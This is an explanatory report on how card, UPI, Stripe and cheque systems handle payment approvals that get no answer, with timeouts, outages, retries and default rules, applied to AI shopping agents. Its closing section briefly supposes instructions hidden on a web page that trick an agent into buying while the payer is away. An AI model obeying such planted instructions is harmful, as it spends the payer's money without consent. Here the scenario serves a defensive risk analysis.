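Roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of challenges succeed worldwide. Ravelin, a fraud-prevention company, defines the success rate as the share of issued challenges that succeed. Its figures come from its *Global Payments Report 2026* (2026), and those for Arcot, a 3DS service for issuers, come from Broadcom's *Arcot 2026 Payments Report* (2026).

| Source and region | Success rate, earlier period | Success rate, later period |
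|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, Arcot network | 78.8% (February 2025) | 79.5% (February 2026) |
| Ravelin, global | 74% (January–July 2024) | 76% (January–July 2025) |
| Ravelin, Europe | 73% (January–July 2024) | 75% (January–July 2025) |
| Ravelin, North America | 84% (January–July 2024) | 85% (January–July 2025) |

The Arcot network handled 223.5 million transactions in February 2026, and issuers challenged 39.1 percent of them. Of those challenges, 79.5 percent succeeded, so nearly 18 million transactions, or about 8 percent of the total, ended in an unsuccessful challenge. In their latest data, Broadcom and Ravelin both put the frictionless share at about 58 percent. It had risen in Broadcom's data and fallen in Ravelin's, so there is no clear trend towards asking payers less often.

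These rates do not show how many people abandoned a purchase, because challenges can be unsuccessful for other reasons. The phone may have had no signal, the customer may have missed the "Complete" button, or the challenge may have correctly stopped a thief who did not have the cardholder's phone.

Forter's *PSD2* (2026) tries to count only the loss of genuine customers, and reports that one in six in Europe fails or abandons 3DS, rising to one in four in Germany and Austria. Forter sells fraud-prevention services to merchants and has an interest in making the problem look large. Ravelin's overall 3DS success rate for Europe was 83 percent, which implies about the same share of failures. But Ravelin's failures presumably include some criminals, and Forter's should not, so Forter's figure would be expected to be lower. The similarity may be because the two companies see different merchants.

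Nearly all of these challenges probably went to people doing their own shopping, since agents made very few payments in the periods covered. Those people had just decided to buy something and were usually at the checkout, yet about a fifth to a quarter of the challenges failed. A payer whose agent shops at an arbitrary moment is probably less likely to complete a challenge within ten minutes, but these figures don't show by how much.

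### Waiting for up to a week

EMVCo's *Decoupled Authentication* describes a way to authenticate a payer who cannot use the ordinary challenge, for example because they ordered by telephone or are using a voice assistant that cannot display the issuer's page. The issuer contacts the payer separately, perhaps by text message, email, telephone call or banking app notification, and the checkout page does not have to stay open.

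A merchant has to opt in to decoupled authentication by stating in its authentication request that it will accept it and giving the longest time it will wait. The permitted values in Cybersource's developer documentation for the time field, *payerAuthEnrollService_decoupledAuthenticationMaxTime*, run from 1 to 10,080 minutes (seven days). Global Payments uses 40 minutes in its sample request. If the merchant leaves out the opt-in field, the issuer should assume that the merchant does not accept decoupled authentication.

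If the issuer agrees, it returns status D and contacts the payer. Once the payer has answered, the issuer sends the result to the merchant's 3DS provider. In Global Payments' version, the provider sends a notification to a web address that the merchant has set up, and the merchant collects the proof of authentication and requests authorisation. The merchant does not necessarily lose its protection against fraud losses by waiting. For at least one card brand, IXOPAY's *Brand Specific Guidelines* treat a successful decoupled authentication as a full authentication, with the issuer liable.

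The longer wait is not always possible. It was introduced in version 2.2.0 of the protocol, according to Visa's comparison of versions, and not every issuer's server supports it, so the merchant has to check for each card. CardinalCommerce's reason codes cover two other obstacles. Code 23 means that the issuer requires decoupled authentication but the merchant has not asked for it, and code 25 means that the issuer will not try to reach the payer because the merchant has allowed too little time. If the payer has not answered when the merchant's limit runs out, the code is 24.

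An ordinary challenge can also turn into a decoupled one. If the cardholder or the issuer has technical trouble, the issuer may send status D as the result of the challenge, and the merchant's server acknowledges it and starts a new request. EMVCo presents this as a remedy for problems such as a poor internet connection. An issuer might also use it when a payer hasn't replied, but the merchant would have to support it too.

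Decoupled authentication also works for requests that a merchant starts, such as those for subscriptions, delayed shipments and flash sales. Broadcom's *Arcot EMV 3DS Processing Recommendations* (2024) describes these requests as generated without any activity by the cardholder and roughly equivalent to merchant-initiated transactions. An agent's purchase doesn't fit that description well, but decoupled authentication is also available for purchases in a browser or an app, and Global Payments' sample is a browser purchase.

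EMVCo did not design the option for AI agents, but it has since set up a task force on agent payments. Manahan (2026) reports that the task force will help evaluate how 3DS can best support these payments. The specification already allows a long wait for an absent payer, so the harder part may be persuading merchants to offer it.

### What can change during the wait

Merchants have good reason to hesitate, because the terms of the purchase can change before the payer answers. If the seats go up from 460 to 480 dollars overnight and the payer wakes and approves 460, the seller has to honour the old price or ask again where dynamic linking applies.

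Stock is a bigger problem for tickets. 3DS authenticates payers but doesn't reserve seats, so the seller has to decide whether to hold them while it waits for approval. Holding two seats for eight hours does little harm if the hall is half empty, but if the show is selling out, the seller may turn away other buyers for someone who never answers. A seller that doesn't hold the seats may receive an approval after they have sold. It should check its stock again after the approval arrives and before it requests authorisation, to avoid having to refund the payer.

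The seller also has no claim on the payer's money during the wait, because the issuer places no hold on the balance until it authorises the payment. If a payer has 600 dollars at two in the morning and 300 after the rent goes out at six, the issuer may decline a purchase the payer approves after that.

An agent that gets no reply from one ticket seller may order similar seats from another. The payer could then wake to two requests for 460 dollars each, mistake the second for a reminder and approve both. A ten-minute limit makes this less likely because the first request soon expires. If requests stay open for several days, the agent has to cancel the first order before it places another.

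How long a shop should wait therefore depends on what it sells. A shop selling washing powder could wait a week with little risk, since the price and stock will probably be much the same. For concert tickets, even an hour may be too long. EMVCo still lists flash sales among the uses of decoupled authentication, presumably because a shop can take a rush of orders first and authenticate the buyers afterwards. That works only if the shop reserves the goods in the meantime.

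### A payer who is asleep

An approval request starts as pending and can end in four ways. The table uses CardinalCommerce's codes, which follow version 2.2.0 of the protocol.

| State | What has happened | Typical 3DS codes | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | The issuer has asked for an answer and the time limit has not passed | Status C, or D if decoupled | Any of the four states below |
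| Approved | The payer has authenticated in time | Status Y | The merchant requests authorisation |
| Refused | The payer has cancelled, or the issuer has rejected the request | Cancel code 01, or status R | The agent should stop and consult the payer |
| Expired | Nobody has answered in time | Cancel code 04, or 03 if decoupled; reason 14 or 24 | The order lapses, or the merchant makes a new request |
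| Failed | The payer has not passed the check, or something has broken | Status N or U; reason 22 for a technical fault at the issuer | A new request, or another way to pay |

The status letter alone does not always identify the state. EMVCo allows only Y, N or D in the final message of a challenge, and none of these specifically means that the cardholder did not respond. To determine why a request ended, an agent also needs the reason or cancel code, which the merchant may not pass on.

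In this example, the concert tickets go on sale at two in the morning, when the payer is asleep with the phone on silent, and the issuer asks the payer to authenticate. The first column below shows an ordinary challenge. The second shows a case where the merchant has offered to wait 480 minutes, the issuer has agreed, and the seller holds both the seats and the price.

| Time | Ordinary challenge | Decoupled authentication |
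|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent orders two seats for 460 dollars. The issuer returns status C and sends a notification to the payer's phone. | The agent places the same order. The issuer returns status D and sends a notification. |
| 02:10 | The request expires. The seller releases the seats. | The request is still pending. |
| 07:15 | The payer wakes and finds a request that no longer works. | The payer wakes, checks the seller and the amount, and approves. The issuer sends status Y. |
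| 07:16 | The agent looks for seats again, if any are left. | The seller requests authorisation, and the issuer approves the payment. |
| 10:00 | | The request would have expired now if the payer had not answered. |

Neither arrangement charges the payer without an answer, but only the second gets them the tickets. A wait of 240 minutes would have ended at six, 75 minutes too soon. The seller can't know when the payer gets up, but the agent may well know from a calendar or earlier mornings, and could ask for a suitable wait if the seller's software allowed it.

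With an ordinary challenge, the agent might instead keep trying. If it placed a new order each time a request expired, it would have sent its 32nd request by 07:15. The issuer would probably have blocked it long before then. If not, the payer would wake to notifications for 31 expired requests and one that was still open, with five minutes left to answer it.

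## When the bank's systems do not answer

A purchase normally stops if the payer ignores a challenge, but it often goes ahead if the issuer's computers fail to respond, because the card network answers for the issuer or the merchant decides to take the risk. PXP's *Error handling*, a guide for merchants, treats a challenge that times out as a failed authentication. After a technical fault, however, it advises the merchant to retry once and, if that fails, to request authorisation without 3DS. The merchant then bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent.

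The difference is reasonable because a person's silence is weak evidence that something is wrong, since the shopper may be a thief, while a broken server is not evidence about the payer. A server failure also affects many people at once. If a large bank's server fails on the morning the tickets go on sale, strictly refusing payments would shut out all of that bank's customers, whereas a ticket seller loses only one sale when one payer is asleep.

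### When the issuer cannot authenticate the payer

If the issuer's access control server is unavailable or too slow, Visa's Attempts Server usually replies in its place, according to Visa's *PSD2 SCA for Remote Electronic Transactions Implementation Guide* (2023). The merchant receives status A, the code for an attempted authentication, and the issuer becomes liable for fraud even though nobody has checked who is paying. The issuer can still decline the payment at authorisation if its authorisation system is working.

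The merchant can do nothing about the issuer's server, and the rule gives the issuer a reason to keep it running. Mastercard also protects merchants from liability if they have attempted authentication. Its *Revised Standards for Europe Region PSD2 RTS Compliance for Remote Electronic Transactions* (2022) dates this liability shift in Europe to 18 October 2019.

Mastercard also offers issuers Smart Authentication Stand-In, a service that assesses fraud risk when they can't. The table shows the results for merchants and the party liable for fraud, according to IXOPAY. Where IXOPAY lists the acquirer as liable, the merchant usually pays in the end.

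| What happens during the outage | Status | Liable for fraud | Fails open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa replies with proof of an attempt | A | Issuer | Open |
| Visa replies without proof | A | Acquirer | Open, at the merchant's risk |
| Visa's attempts service does not cover the payment | N | Acquirer | Closed, unless the merchant goes ahead anyway |
| Mastercard finds a low risk | Y | Issuer | Open |
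| Mastercard finds a higher risk | A | Issuer | Open |
| Neither the issuer nor Mastercard can assess the payment | A | Issuer | Open |
| The merchant has told Mastercard that a challenge is mandatory | N | Acquirer | Closed |

Mastercard's low-risk result uses the same letter, Y, as a payment the payer has confirmed in a banking app. An agent that records every Y as its owner's approval would be wrong in the low-risk case, because the owner never saw a request.

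Mastercard does not, however, stand in for a mandatory challenge. IXOPAY tells European merchants to mark the challenge as mandatory for the first payment in a recurring series. During an outage, an agent may therefore be able to buy a pair of shoes but not start a gym membership. Mastercard also doesn't stand in for requests that a merchant starts without the payer, such as those for later subscription payments.

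Visa's service excludes non-reloadable prepaid cards, according to the payment processor Checkout.com's *Diagnose authentication failures* (2025). A payer might choose such a card for an agent because the agent can't spend more than the balance. The exclusion restricts the card further, because a merchant that goes ahead with a payment without authentication gets no protection.

Even a protected merchant may lose the sale. In observations published by FF News, Microsoft reported that while European issuers were introducing SCA, they approved a smaller share of payments when a network had stood in for authentication. This is unsurprising, since the issuers are liable for payments nobody has authenticated.

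### Two mornings without Mastercard authentication

The fault may also lie between the merchant and the network. *Operational resilience* (Wu, 2021), an article for merchants who use the acquirer Barclaycard, describes a remedy that grew out of a task force started by Barclays and the retailer John Lewis. The merchant requests authorisation without 3DS and adds a flag showing that an outage prevented authentication. The issuer applies its usual fraud checks and may decline the payment. Acquirers limit how often merchants can use the flag, and merchants must return to 3DS as soon as it works.

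The Dutch payment company Pay.nl used such a flag on 30 November 2022, when Mastercard's authentication service was failing. Pay.nl's *MasterCard Securecode issues* (2022) records a peak in failures between 09:21 and 10:30 and the last successful payment with the flag at 13:28. The company warned that banks might decline some of these payments. With the flag, a payment goes through without authentication if the issuer agrees. The merchant pays for any fraud. Visa's rules, for example, protect merchants only if they have proof that authentication was completed or attempted.

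Monext's *Some merchants may experience disruption on 3DS transactions* (2026) records another Mastercard fault, which began at about 09:00 on 15 July 2026. Authentication had largely recovered by 10:59, but errors were still occurring at 12:21. A fix was in place by 13:12, and Monext closed the incident the next morning. During the fault, sessions on Monext's payment pages could expire. An expired session fails closed, so the merchant loses the sale. An agent could easily conclude that its owner had ignored an approval request that Mastercard had never passed on.

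A fault can also affect only the purchases that need a person's approval. In a 32-minute incident that Broadcom reported, a server on the merchants' side had trouble processing the results of challenges, while purchases without a challenge went through normally. The shop may never receive an approval that the payer gave, as with a missed "Complete" button.

### No emergency exemption in Europe

Card terminals in shops can sometimes accept a payment offline, without first getting the issuer's approval. A company developing a terminal app for phones wanted to do this during cyber-attacks and internet failures, and told the EBA that Denmark and several other countries were preparing laws to require it. The app could take only contactless payments, which do not support offline PIN checks. The EBA's *SCA exception for Contactless only terminals (SoftPOS) in case of emergency* rejected skipping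 strong customer authentication (SCA), because the regulation has no exemption for emergencies. The payer must authenticate unless the payment qualifies for one of the ordinary exemptions.

Offline acceptance fails open, since the shop hands over the goods before the issuer has decided. If the account is empty, the card network's rules determine whether the shop or the issuer takes the loss. An agent that shops online can't use offline acceptance, but the EBA's reasoning applies to its purchases too.

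Visa reminds issuers that a payment with only proof of an attempt has not been through SCA. Issuers have to decide whether they could justify the approval to their national regulator as an exceptional case, or whether the low-value exemption applies. The EBA's answer makes the exceptional-case argument look weak. A 25-euro grocery order could go through under the low-value exemption, but two tickets for 460 euros would need a different one. So the networks' liability rules encourage merchants to carry on during an outage, while European law requires the issuer to refuse most of the larger payments.

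### When the network decides for the issuer

Visa also has a backup for authorisation, called stand-in processing. If the issuer is unavailable, misses the time limit for a reply or is near capacity, Visa approves or declines the payment itself. The backup covers every issuer on Visa's network, is also used during planned maintenance and takes milliseconds, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

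The issuer sets the conditions for stand-in processing beforehand. It can limit the size of a single payment and the number and total value of payments per day, and it chooses the highest fraud-risk score it will accept. Visa also checks the card's details and declines cards reported lost or stolen. It approves payments that pass every check, declines the rest and notifies the issuer afterwards. The issuer is responsible for whatever Visa approves. Stand-in processing therefore fails open below the issuer's limits and closed above them.

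These limits may not reflect the limits a payer has set for an agent. In Visa's guide, an issuer's example limits apply to a whole range of card numbers. Suppose a payer caps an agent's purchases at 500 dollars in the bank's app, and the bank's stand-in limit is 1,000 dollars. Unless the bank has also given Visa the cap, a 540-dollar purchase that the bank would have declined could go through during an outage.

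Marqeta's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2026) reports that at 10:41 Pacific time on 26 August 2026, the card processor noticed that the network was deciding on payments that Marqeta would normally have authorised in real time. Marqeta first thought that all card networks were affected, then narrowed the problem to Visa and suspected a fault in an outside connection. It gave the all-clear at 11:48. These payments would have looked normal to a shopper, but a cap that only Marqeta's system could check would have had no effect on them.

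In August 2020, Visa announced a version of stand-in processing that uses a deep-learning model of each cardholder's past behaviour to make decisions more like the issuer's own. Digital Transactions reported that in Visa's tests, the model's decisions matched the issuer's probable decision 95 percent of the time. That was before AI agents made purchases. A cardholder who has just started using an agent may suddenly buy different things at different hours, and the model might be less accurate for that cardholder until it has data on some of the agent's purchases.

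The two backups can also work together. If both of the issuer's systems are down, Visa may supply proof of an attempt and then approve the payment, provided it is within the issuer's limits. The sleeping payer's agent, which got no tickets when the systems were working because the challenge expired, would then get them. Visa lets European issuers refuse stand-in payments that have only proof of an attempt and no valid exemption, but this setting is off by default.

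An issuer can prevent this by changing the setting. It may also do so by accident, because Visa declines all online purchases when it stands in for an issuer that has not supplied the keys needed to check proofs of authentication.

### A payment with an unknown outcome

Stand-in processing works because the network detects that the issuer has not responded. A harder problem arises when the issuer responds but the response is lost on the way back. Suppose the agent sends its 460-dollar order and the connection drops. The agent cannot tell whether the seller never received the order or the issuer approved the payment a second before the connection failed.

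The usual remedy between banks is a reversal, a request that a bank undo a payment if it made one. *Compliance for successful Debit reversals* (2017), a circular from the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), sets rules for reversals on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the system NPCI runs for instant payments between bank accounts. When a payer's bank does not respond to a debit request, UPI sends it a reversal. If the bank never took the money, it declines the reversal with the code ND, so that nobody credits the payer by mistake. If its main computer is down, it should store the reversal and process it later.

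A reversal fails closed, because it cancels a payment whose result is in doubt, but the payer may have to wait for the money. NPCI issued the circular because some banks were not processing reversals, and customers were complaining that money had left their accounts for payments that were declined. It also found that many banks did not compare their records with NPCI's every day, although they were required to.

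An agent or a shop often has no way to send a reversal, so it tries again. In this example, the seller received the first order, but its reply got lost.

| Time | What the agent does | Total charged if the seller treats each order as new | Total charged if the seller recognises the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Orders two seats for 460 dollars | $460 | $460 |
| 02:00:10 | Waits, but receives no reply | $460 | $460 |
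| 02:00:30 | Sends the order again | $920 | $460 |

The agent's 500-dollar limit may not prevent the second charge. If the agent counts only confirmed payments, its total is still zero when it tries again, and each order is below the limit. The seller's approach fails open, and the payer is 460 dollars short until somebody notices and arranges a refund.

### One key for every retry

A seller can recognise a repeated order if the buyer's software sends an idempotency key, a unique identifier that it creates once and includes with the order and every retry. Spree Commerce's *Idempotency* explains how this works in its online shop software. The shop processes the first request and saves the response for 24 hours. If the same key arrives again with the same details, the shop returns the saved response instead of carrying out the request again.

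Checkout.com accepts idempotency keys for payments, refunds and several other operations, according to its *Idempotency* (2026). In *Agentic commerce in production*, OpenAI asks merchants to test these keys before they start selling through its agents. A repeated request must produce the same result, and a request that reuses a key with different details must produce an error. If the agent's order changes from 460 to 480 dollars, a retry with the old key therefore produces an error instead of a more expensive purchase.

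The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of rules for messages between agents and shops, makes the key an optional header. An agent that leaves it out can still place an order, but loses this protection when a reply goes missing.

The same key also has to be available after the agent fails. A conventional program can save the key before it sends the order and reuse it after a crash. An agent that starts its task afresh may fill a new basket and create a new key, and the shop is then likely to treat the order as new. The ordinary software around the language model should therefore create the key and store it with the task, so that the model can't replace it by accident. A stored key is still little help if the agent goes to a different ticket seller, which would not recognise it, or tries again two days later at a shop that deletes keys after 24 hours.

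Before retrying, an agent could check whether the first order went through. The interface that Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* recommends to merchants includes a query for this. But the agent needs the order number to use it, and that number may have been in the lost reply.

Retries can multiply if several systems make them independently. Checkout.com can automatically retry some merchant-initiated payments after a network time-out, and the merchant's software and the agent may have their own retry rules. If each of the three tries up to three times, one instruction from the payer could produce 27 attempts. An idempotency key shared by all three systems would keep those attempts from becoming 27 charges.

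### UPI treats the missing answer as a yes

UPI needs a different rule for the later part of a payment, because the payer's bank takes the money before the payee's bank confirms receiving it. NPCI used to treat a payment as declined if the payee's bank never answered. Since 1 February 2017, it has treated such payments as "deemed approved", under its *Implementation of Deemed Approved process in UPI* (2017).

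After the payer's bank has debited the account, NPCI asks the payee's bank to credit the money. If it gets no reply, it asks the bank up to three times whether the credit went through. If there is still no reply, it sends a request to reverse the credit. If the payee's bank confirms the reversal, the payment is declined. If the bank does not answer the reversal request either, NPCI settles the payment between the banks as though it had succeeded. The payer's bank must not refund the customer on its own initiative. The payee's bank must find out what happened, then either confirm that it has credited the payee or return the money.

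The weakness of the old rule was that the payer and the payee could both end up with the money. This happened when the payee's bank had credited the payment and only its reply was missing, because the payer still got a refund. The new rule treats an unanswered payment as successful, so the bank that failed to answer holds the money and has to sort out the problem. If the payment had actually failed, that bank must return the money, but the payer has to wait for it.

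The Reserve Bank of India's *Harmonisation of Turn Around Time (TAT) and customer compensation for failed transactions* (2019) limits that wait. If a transfer does not reach the payee's account, the payee's bank must return it by the day after the payment. If a shop has received no confirmation of a payment, the deadline is five days. After either deadline, the customer is due 100 rupees for each day of delay, without having to complain. Under NPCI's *Harmonisation of Turn Around Time(TAT) and customer compensation for failed transaction*, if a shop's bank does not accept a claim of this kind within four days, NPCI takes the amount and the compensation from that bank.

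The rule was still in use in 2025, but under it payers' banks were disputing payments before the payees' banks had time to check them, and an open dispute could block the return of the money. Since 15 February 2025, under NPCI's *Auto acceptance & rejection of chargeback basis the TCC & Returns* (2025), the system has settled many of these disputes automatically, based on whether the payee's bank confirms the credit or returns the money.

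NPCI sends "deemed" to the payer's app as a result separate from success, failure and partial success. An agent that receives it should wait. If the agent treated everything except success as failure, it would pay again, and the payer could be without both sums for days.

### When checking makes the outage worse

UPI's experience in the spring of 2025 suggests that agents should limit how often they check a payment's status, even though checking can't charge anyone twice. On 12 April, UPI suffered a nationwide outage, its fourth outage in less than three weeks. IANS, in *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage to avoid UPI outage*, blamed it on relentless status checks by banks. Kawale, in *NPCI steps up UPI vigil to prevent future disruptions in core network*, reported slightly more cautiously that an analysis had found these checks contributed to the downtime.

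In *NPCI Issues 2 Circulars on API Usage* (Kawale and Panda, 2025), a senior banker explains that banks could check the status of payments without limit, so when one part of the system slowed down, they sent more checks and slowed it further. Each bank had good reason to check, since its customers wanted to know where their money was.

NPCI then told banks to wait 90 seconds before the first status check and to make no more than three checks, preferably within two hours. If the system still can't find the payment, the bank must wait for the settlement records. Since June 2025, NPCI has also given banks less time to respond, with 15 seconds for a payment request, down from 30, and 10 seconds for a status check, according to Inc42's *UPI Gets Faster As NPCI’s New Mandates Kick In*.

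Similar limits would suit shopping agents, which could otherwise send thousands of identical queries as soon as a popular shop slowed down. But an agent that has used up its queries has no settlement records to consult, so it would have to leave the order alone and ask its owner to look at the bank account before anyone pays again.

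## What happens when the approver does not reply: deny, pay or wait

Outside the card checkout, payment schemes have quite different rules for when an approver does not reply. If an AI agent requests a refund through the payments company Stripe and no reviewer answers, the request lapses after 14 days and no money moves. If an American business overlooks a suspicious cheque on its bank's list, the bank may pay it the same afternoon. Schemes that pay without a reply mostly rely on an earlier agreement, such as a subscription the payer has already authenticated, while in schemes that deny payment, the payer has usually not agreed to anything yet.

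### Schemes that wait for a yes

Stripe lets a business require a second person's approval for certain actions in its account. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains that an action matching one of the business's rules stops until a designated reviewer, who cannot be the requester, approves or denies it. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the action automatically. If the reviewer denies it, or 14 days pass without approval, Stripe does not carry out the action.

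According to Stripe's *API keys*, a business can tag an API key (the credential a program uses to reach the account) as belonging to an autonomous agent. By default, an agent with a tagged key needs approval to make a refund, cancel a subscription, send an outbound payment or transfer, make a payout or convert currency. Charging a customer does not need approval by default, though the business can add a rule for it. The business can also delete the default rules, which do not cover agents with untagged keys. An owner who works alone can still use approvals, because Stripe counts the agent as a separate party whose requests the owner may review.

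Fourteen days should be enough to cover most holidays, but a request can also expire because no reviewer knew about it. Stripe emails only reviewers whom the business has named individually, and sends no email if the business has assigned the job to a role, such as all administrators. The agent's software immediately gets an error meaning that the action needs approval. If the programmer treats this like any other error, the agent may try again, which could leave the reviewer with two requests for the same refund.

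Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, has a much shorter limit. An agent sends Link a "spend request" with an amount and a description of the purchase, and the customer approves it with a fingerprint, face or passkey. Link then gives the agent a card number that works once. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the customer has 30 minutes to respond, though Link's help page gives the limit as 30 minutes in one answer and ten in another. Stripe's command-line tool stops checking for a response after ten minutes by default. A customer who approves in the fifteenth minute may therefore have 460 dollars held on their card for an agent that has stopped waiting. The agent should cancel the request when it stops waiting.

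Other companies can build similar approvals on OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one service with an account held at another. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes an extension, known as CIBA, that lets a user approve on a separate device, usually a phone. One of its examples is a shopper who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. When an agent's payment needs approval, the software could send a request to the payer's bank, which would contact the payer.

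The bank would reply at once with an identifier for the request and its lifetime in seconds. The lifetime is 120 seconds in the specification's example, and the software may ask for a different one. In the simplest version, the software then checks for a result, by default no more than once every five seconds. Until the user approves, it gets one of these responses:

| CIBA response | Meaning | What the software should do |
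|---|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | The user has not answered yet | Keep checking |
| `slow_down` | The user has not answered yet | Wait at least five seconds longer between checks |
| `access_denied` | The user has refused | The standard prescribes no next step |
| `expired_token` | The request's lifetime has run out | Make a new request if it still needs approval |

CIBA denies access by default, because the software gets access only after approval. In another version of CIBA, the bank notifies the software when there is a result, but need not do so when a request expires. An agent that doesn't track the time limit itself could therefore wait indefinitely.

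To prevent unwanted requests, CIBA has an optional secret "user code" that the user must supply before a request can reach their phone. The software must not store the code and should ask for it every time. The code stops a stranger who knows only the user's phone number from sending requests, but it would also stop an agent from requesting approval while the user is in a meeting. Banks can exempt software that has already established a secure session with the user.

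UPI Circle lets one user of India's UPI payment system pay for others, such as a parent or an employee. NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024) defines "partial delegation" as an arrangement in which the other person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. Oracle's *UPI Circle (Partial Delegation) APIs* shows that the debit starts only after the account holder's provider sends back an authorisation. A decline ends the process. Google's *Pocket Money on UPI Circle* gives the account holder ten minutes to accept, the same as for an ordinary card challenge, and suggests that the other person add a note about the payment to get a faster answer.

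Under "full delegation", the other person pays within limits and the account holder hears about it afterwards. NPCI opened UPI Circle to connected devices and software in October 2025, and Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) describes the change as a foundation for payments by AI agents. The caps it lists are the same as those for full delegation, which suggests that the account holder approves an agent once, when linking it, rather than approving each payment. If so, a parent could have ten minutes to approve or refuse a teenager's purchase but would get no such request for an agent's.

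### Schemes that wait for a no

India also has a scheme in which a payment goes ahead if the customer does not respond. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a customer authenticates when registering a mandate for recurring payments and again for the first payment, although the issuer may combine the two steps. At least 24 hours before each later payment, the issuer must send a notice with the merchant's name, the amount and the time of the debit. The customer can opt out of that payment or of the whole mandate.

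Opting out requires authentication, so a customer has to do more to stop a payment than to allow it. The check makes it harder for somebody else to cancel the customer's insurance. But it also means that an agent that manages the customer's email could spot an unwanted renewal and still be unable to stop it. (It could equally file the notice away before the customer has read it.)

The default changes for payments above 15,000 rupees. The customer has to authenticate each one, so the payment is not made if they do not reply. The threshold is 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

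American banks use both defaults in positive pay, a fraud check on cheques. A business uploads details of the cheques it has written, and the bank compares them with the cheques presented for payment. The bank lists any mismatch as an exception, which the business must choose to pay or return by a deadline, often the same day. Chase's *Fraud protection services* says the bank will return every exception the business has not decided on in time. CBNA's *What is a Positive Pay exception?* sets the same default with a noon deadline. According to CBNA's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, the bank also returns unanswered electronic debits, which would take money out of the account, but accepts unanswered credits, which would add money.

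Elsewhere the default varies from one business to another. Boston Private's *Positive pay update* refers to a choice the business makes on its enrolment form, while in Old National's *Small Business Check Positive Pay* the bank sets the default for each business. In U.S. Bank's *Mobile SinglePoint Demo*, which uses invented data, the bank has flagged a cheque for 9,875.21 dollars as a duplicate of one it has already paid. It will pay the cheque unless a user responds by two o'clock. A user returns it as fraudulent or altered at 1:45.

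Reverse positive pay works without an uploaded list. The bank presents every cheque as an exception, and the business looks for any it didn't write. Under NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025), the business can decide between 8:30 and noon, and the bank pays any cheque still undecided at noon.

| Scheme | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe two-party approval | 14 days | The action does not happen |
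| Link spend request | 30 minutes | The agent gets no card |
| CIBA | Varies; 120 seconds in the example | The software gets no access |
| UPI Circle, partial delegation | 10 minutes in Google Pay | The bank does not debit the account |
| Indian recurring payment up to ₹15,000 | At least 24 hours | The payment proceeds |
| Indian recurring payment above ₹15,000 | Until the customer authenticates | The payment does not proceed |
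| Positive pay | Until the bank's deadline | The bank returns or pays the cheque, depending on the settings |
| Reverse positive pay at NBH Bank | 8:30 to noon | The bank pays the cheque |

### When denying is cheaper

A simple calculation explains much of this variation. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered payment is wrong, *L* the loss from paying a wrong one, and *B* the cost of blocking a good one. Paying costs *p* × *L* on average, and denying costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Denying is therefore cheaper when

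*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose blocking a correct payment costs the payer 10 euros in inconvenience and making a wrong one costs 200 euros. The system should then deny unanswered payments if more than 10/210 of them, or about 4.8 percent, are wrong. Otherwise it should pay them.

The threshold moves a long way with the type of payment. The costs in this table are invented but plausible:

| Unanswered payment | *B* | *L* | Deny if the chance of error exceeds |
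|---|---|---|---|
| Household order | €10 | €200 | 4.8% |
| Tickets for a show that is selling out | €150 | €460 | 25% |
| Supplier's invoice that can wait a week | €20 | €5,000 | 0.4% |
| Car insurance premium, paid to the usual insurer | €500 | €50 | 91% |

The insurance premium has a high threshold because a lapse in cover is expensive and an insurer will normally refund an overpayment. The Reserve Bank's higher limit for insurance and credit card bills fits this pattern.

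The two versions of positive pay differ mainly in *p*. In the ordinary version, the list contains only cheques that failed a comparison. Some are harmless, such as a cheque the business forgot to upload or, at Old National, one that a supplier presented after more than 180 days. But the share of bad cheques should be far higher than among cheques in general, and most of the banks above that state a single default return them. In the reverse version, the business wrote nearly every cheque on the list, so paying by default makes more sense. A business whose agent pays invoices could likewise deny payments by default if they do not match a purchase order, and put the rest on a daily list to be paid by default.

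Ordinary fraud rates are well below 4.8 percent. In the European figures for 2024, the highest rate for any category of online card payments without strong customer authentication was 0.17 percent. That is a share of the value of payments rather than their number, but the gap is too wide for the difference to matter much. At 0.17 percent, paying the household order costs 34 cents on average and denying it costs 9.98 euros. Denying it would be cheaper only if a wrong payment cost more than about 5,900 euros. If fraud were the only risk, the rule would let most unanswered purchases through.

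Agents also make mistakes, which fraud statistics do not count. An agent that got one order in 20 wrong would exceed the threshold even without fraud. But the payer can usually return a wrong pair of shoes. If returning them costs 20 euros in postage and trouble, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and blocking the agent's orders would be worthwhile only if it were very unreliable.

### Why silence may still have to mean no

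The calculation should use the chance that an unanswered payment is wrong, which may be higher than the rate for all payments. A payer may not reply because they don't recognise the shop or because a thief has diverted their messages. Silence is weaker evidence of a problem if the same payer often ignores genuine requests.

With the costs of the household order and a fraud rate of 0.17 percent, denial becomes cheaper only if silence is at least about 29 times as likely for a wrong payment as for a good one. If payers miss one genuine request in five, roughly the share of card challenges that fail, silence can be at most five times as likely for a wrong payment. It then raises the chance of fraud from 0.17 percent to no more than about 0.8 percent, which is too low to justify denial. Silence is stronger evidence of fraud when the payer nearly always answers. If a payer misses only one genuine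 request in 50, silence can raise the chance of fraud to almost 8 percent, and the system should deny the payment.

Past fraud rates are also a poor guide if criminals can adapt to the default. If unanswered payments go through, a thief benefits from sending requests when the payer is away. For example, a forger who knows that a business pays exceptions by default, and that its bookkeeper doesn't work on Fridays, will try to present the cheque on a Friday. The forger would gain nothing from this timing if unanswered payments were denied. An agent makes the timing easier because it may have access to the payer's calendar. Somebody who tricked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page could have it buy while the payer was on a long flight. The fraud rate among unanswered payments could therefore rise sharply once a system starts paying them, even if it was low before.

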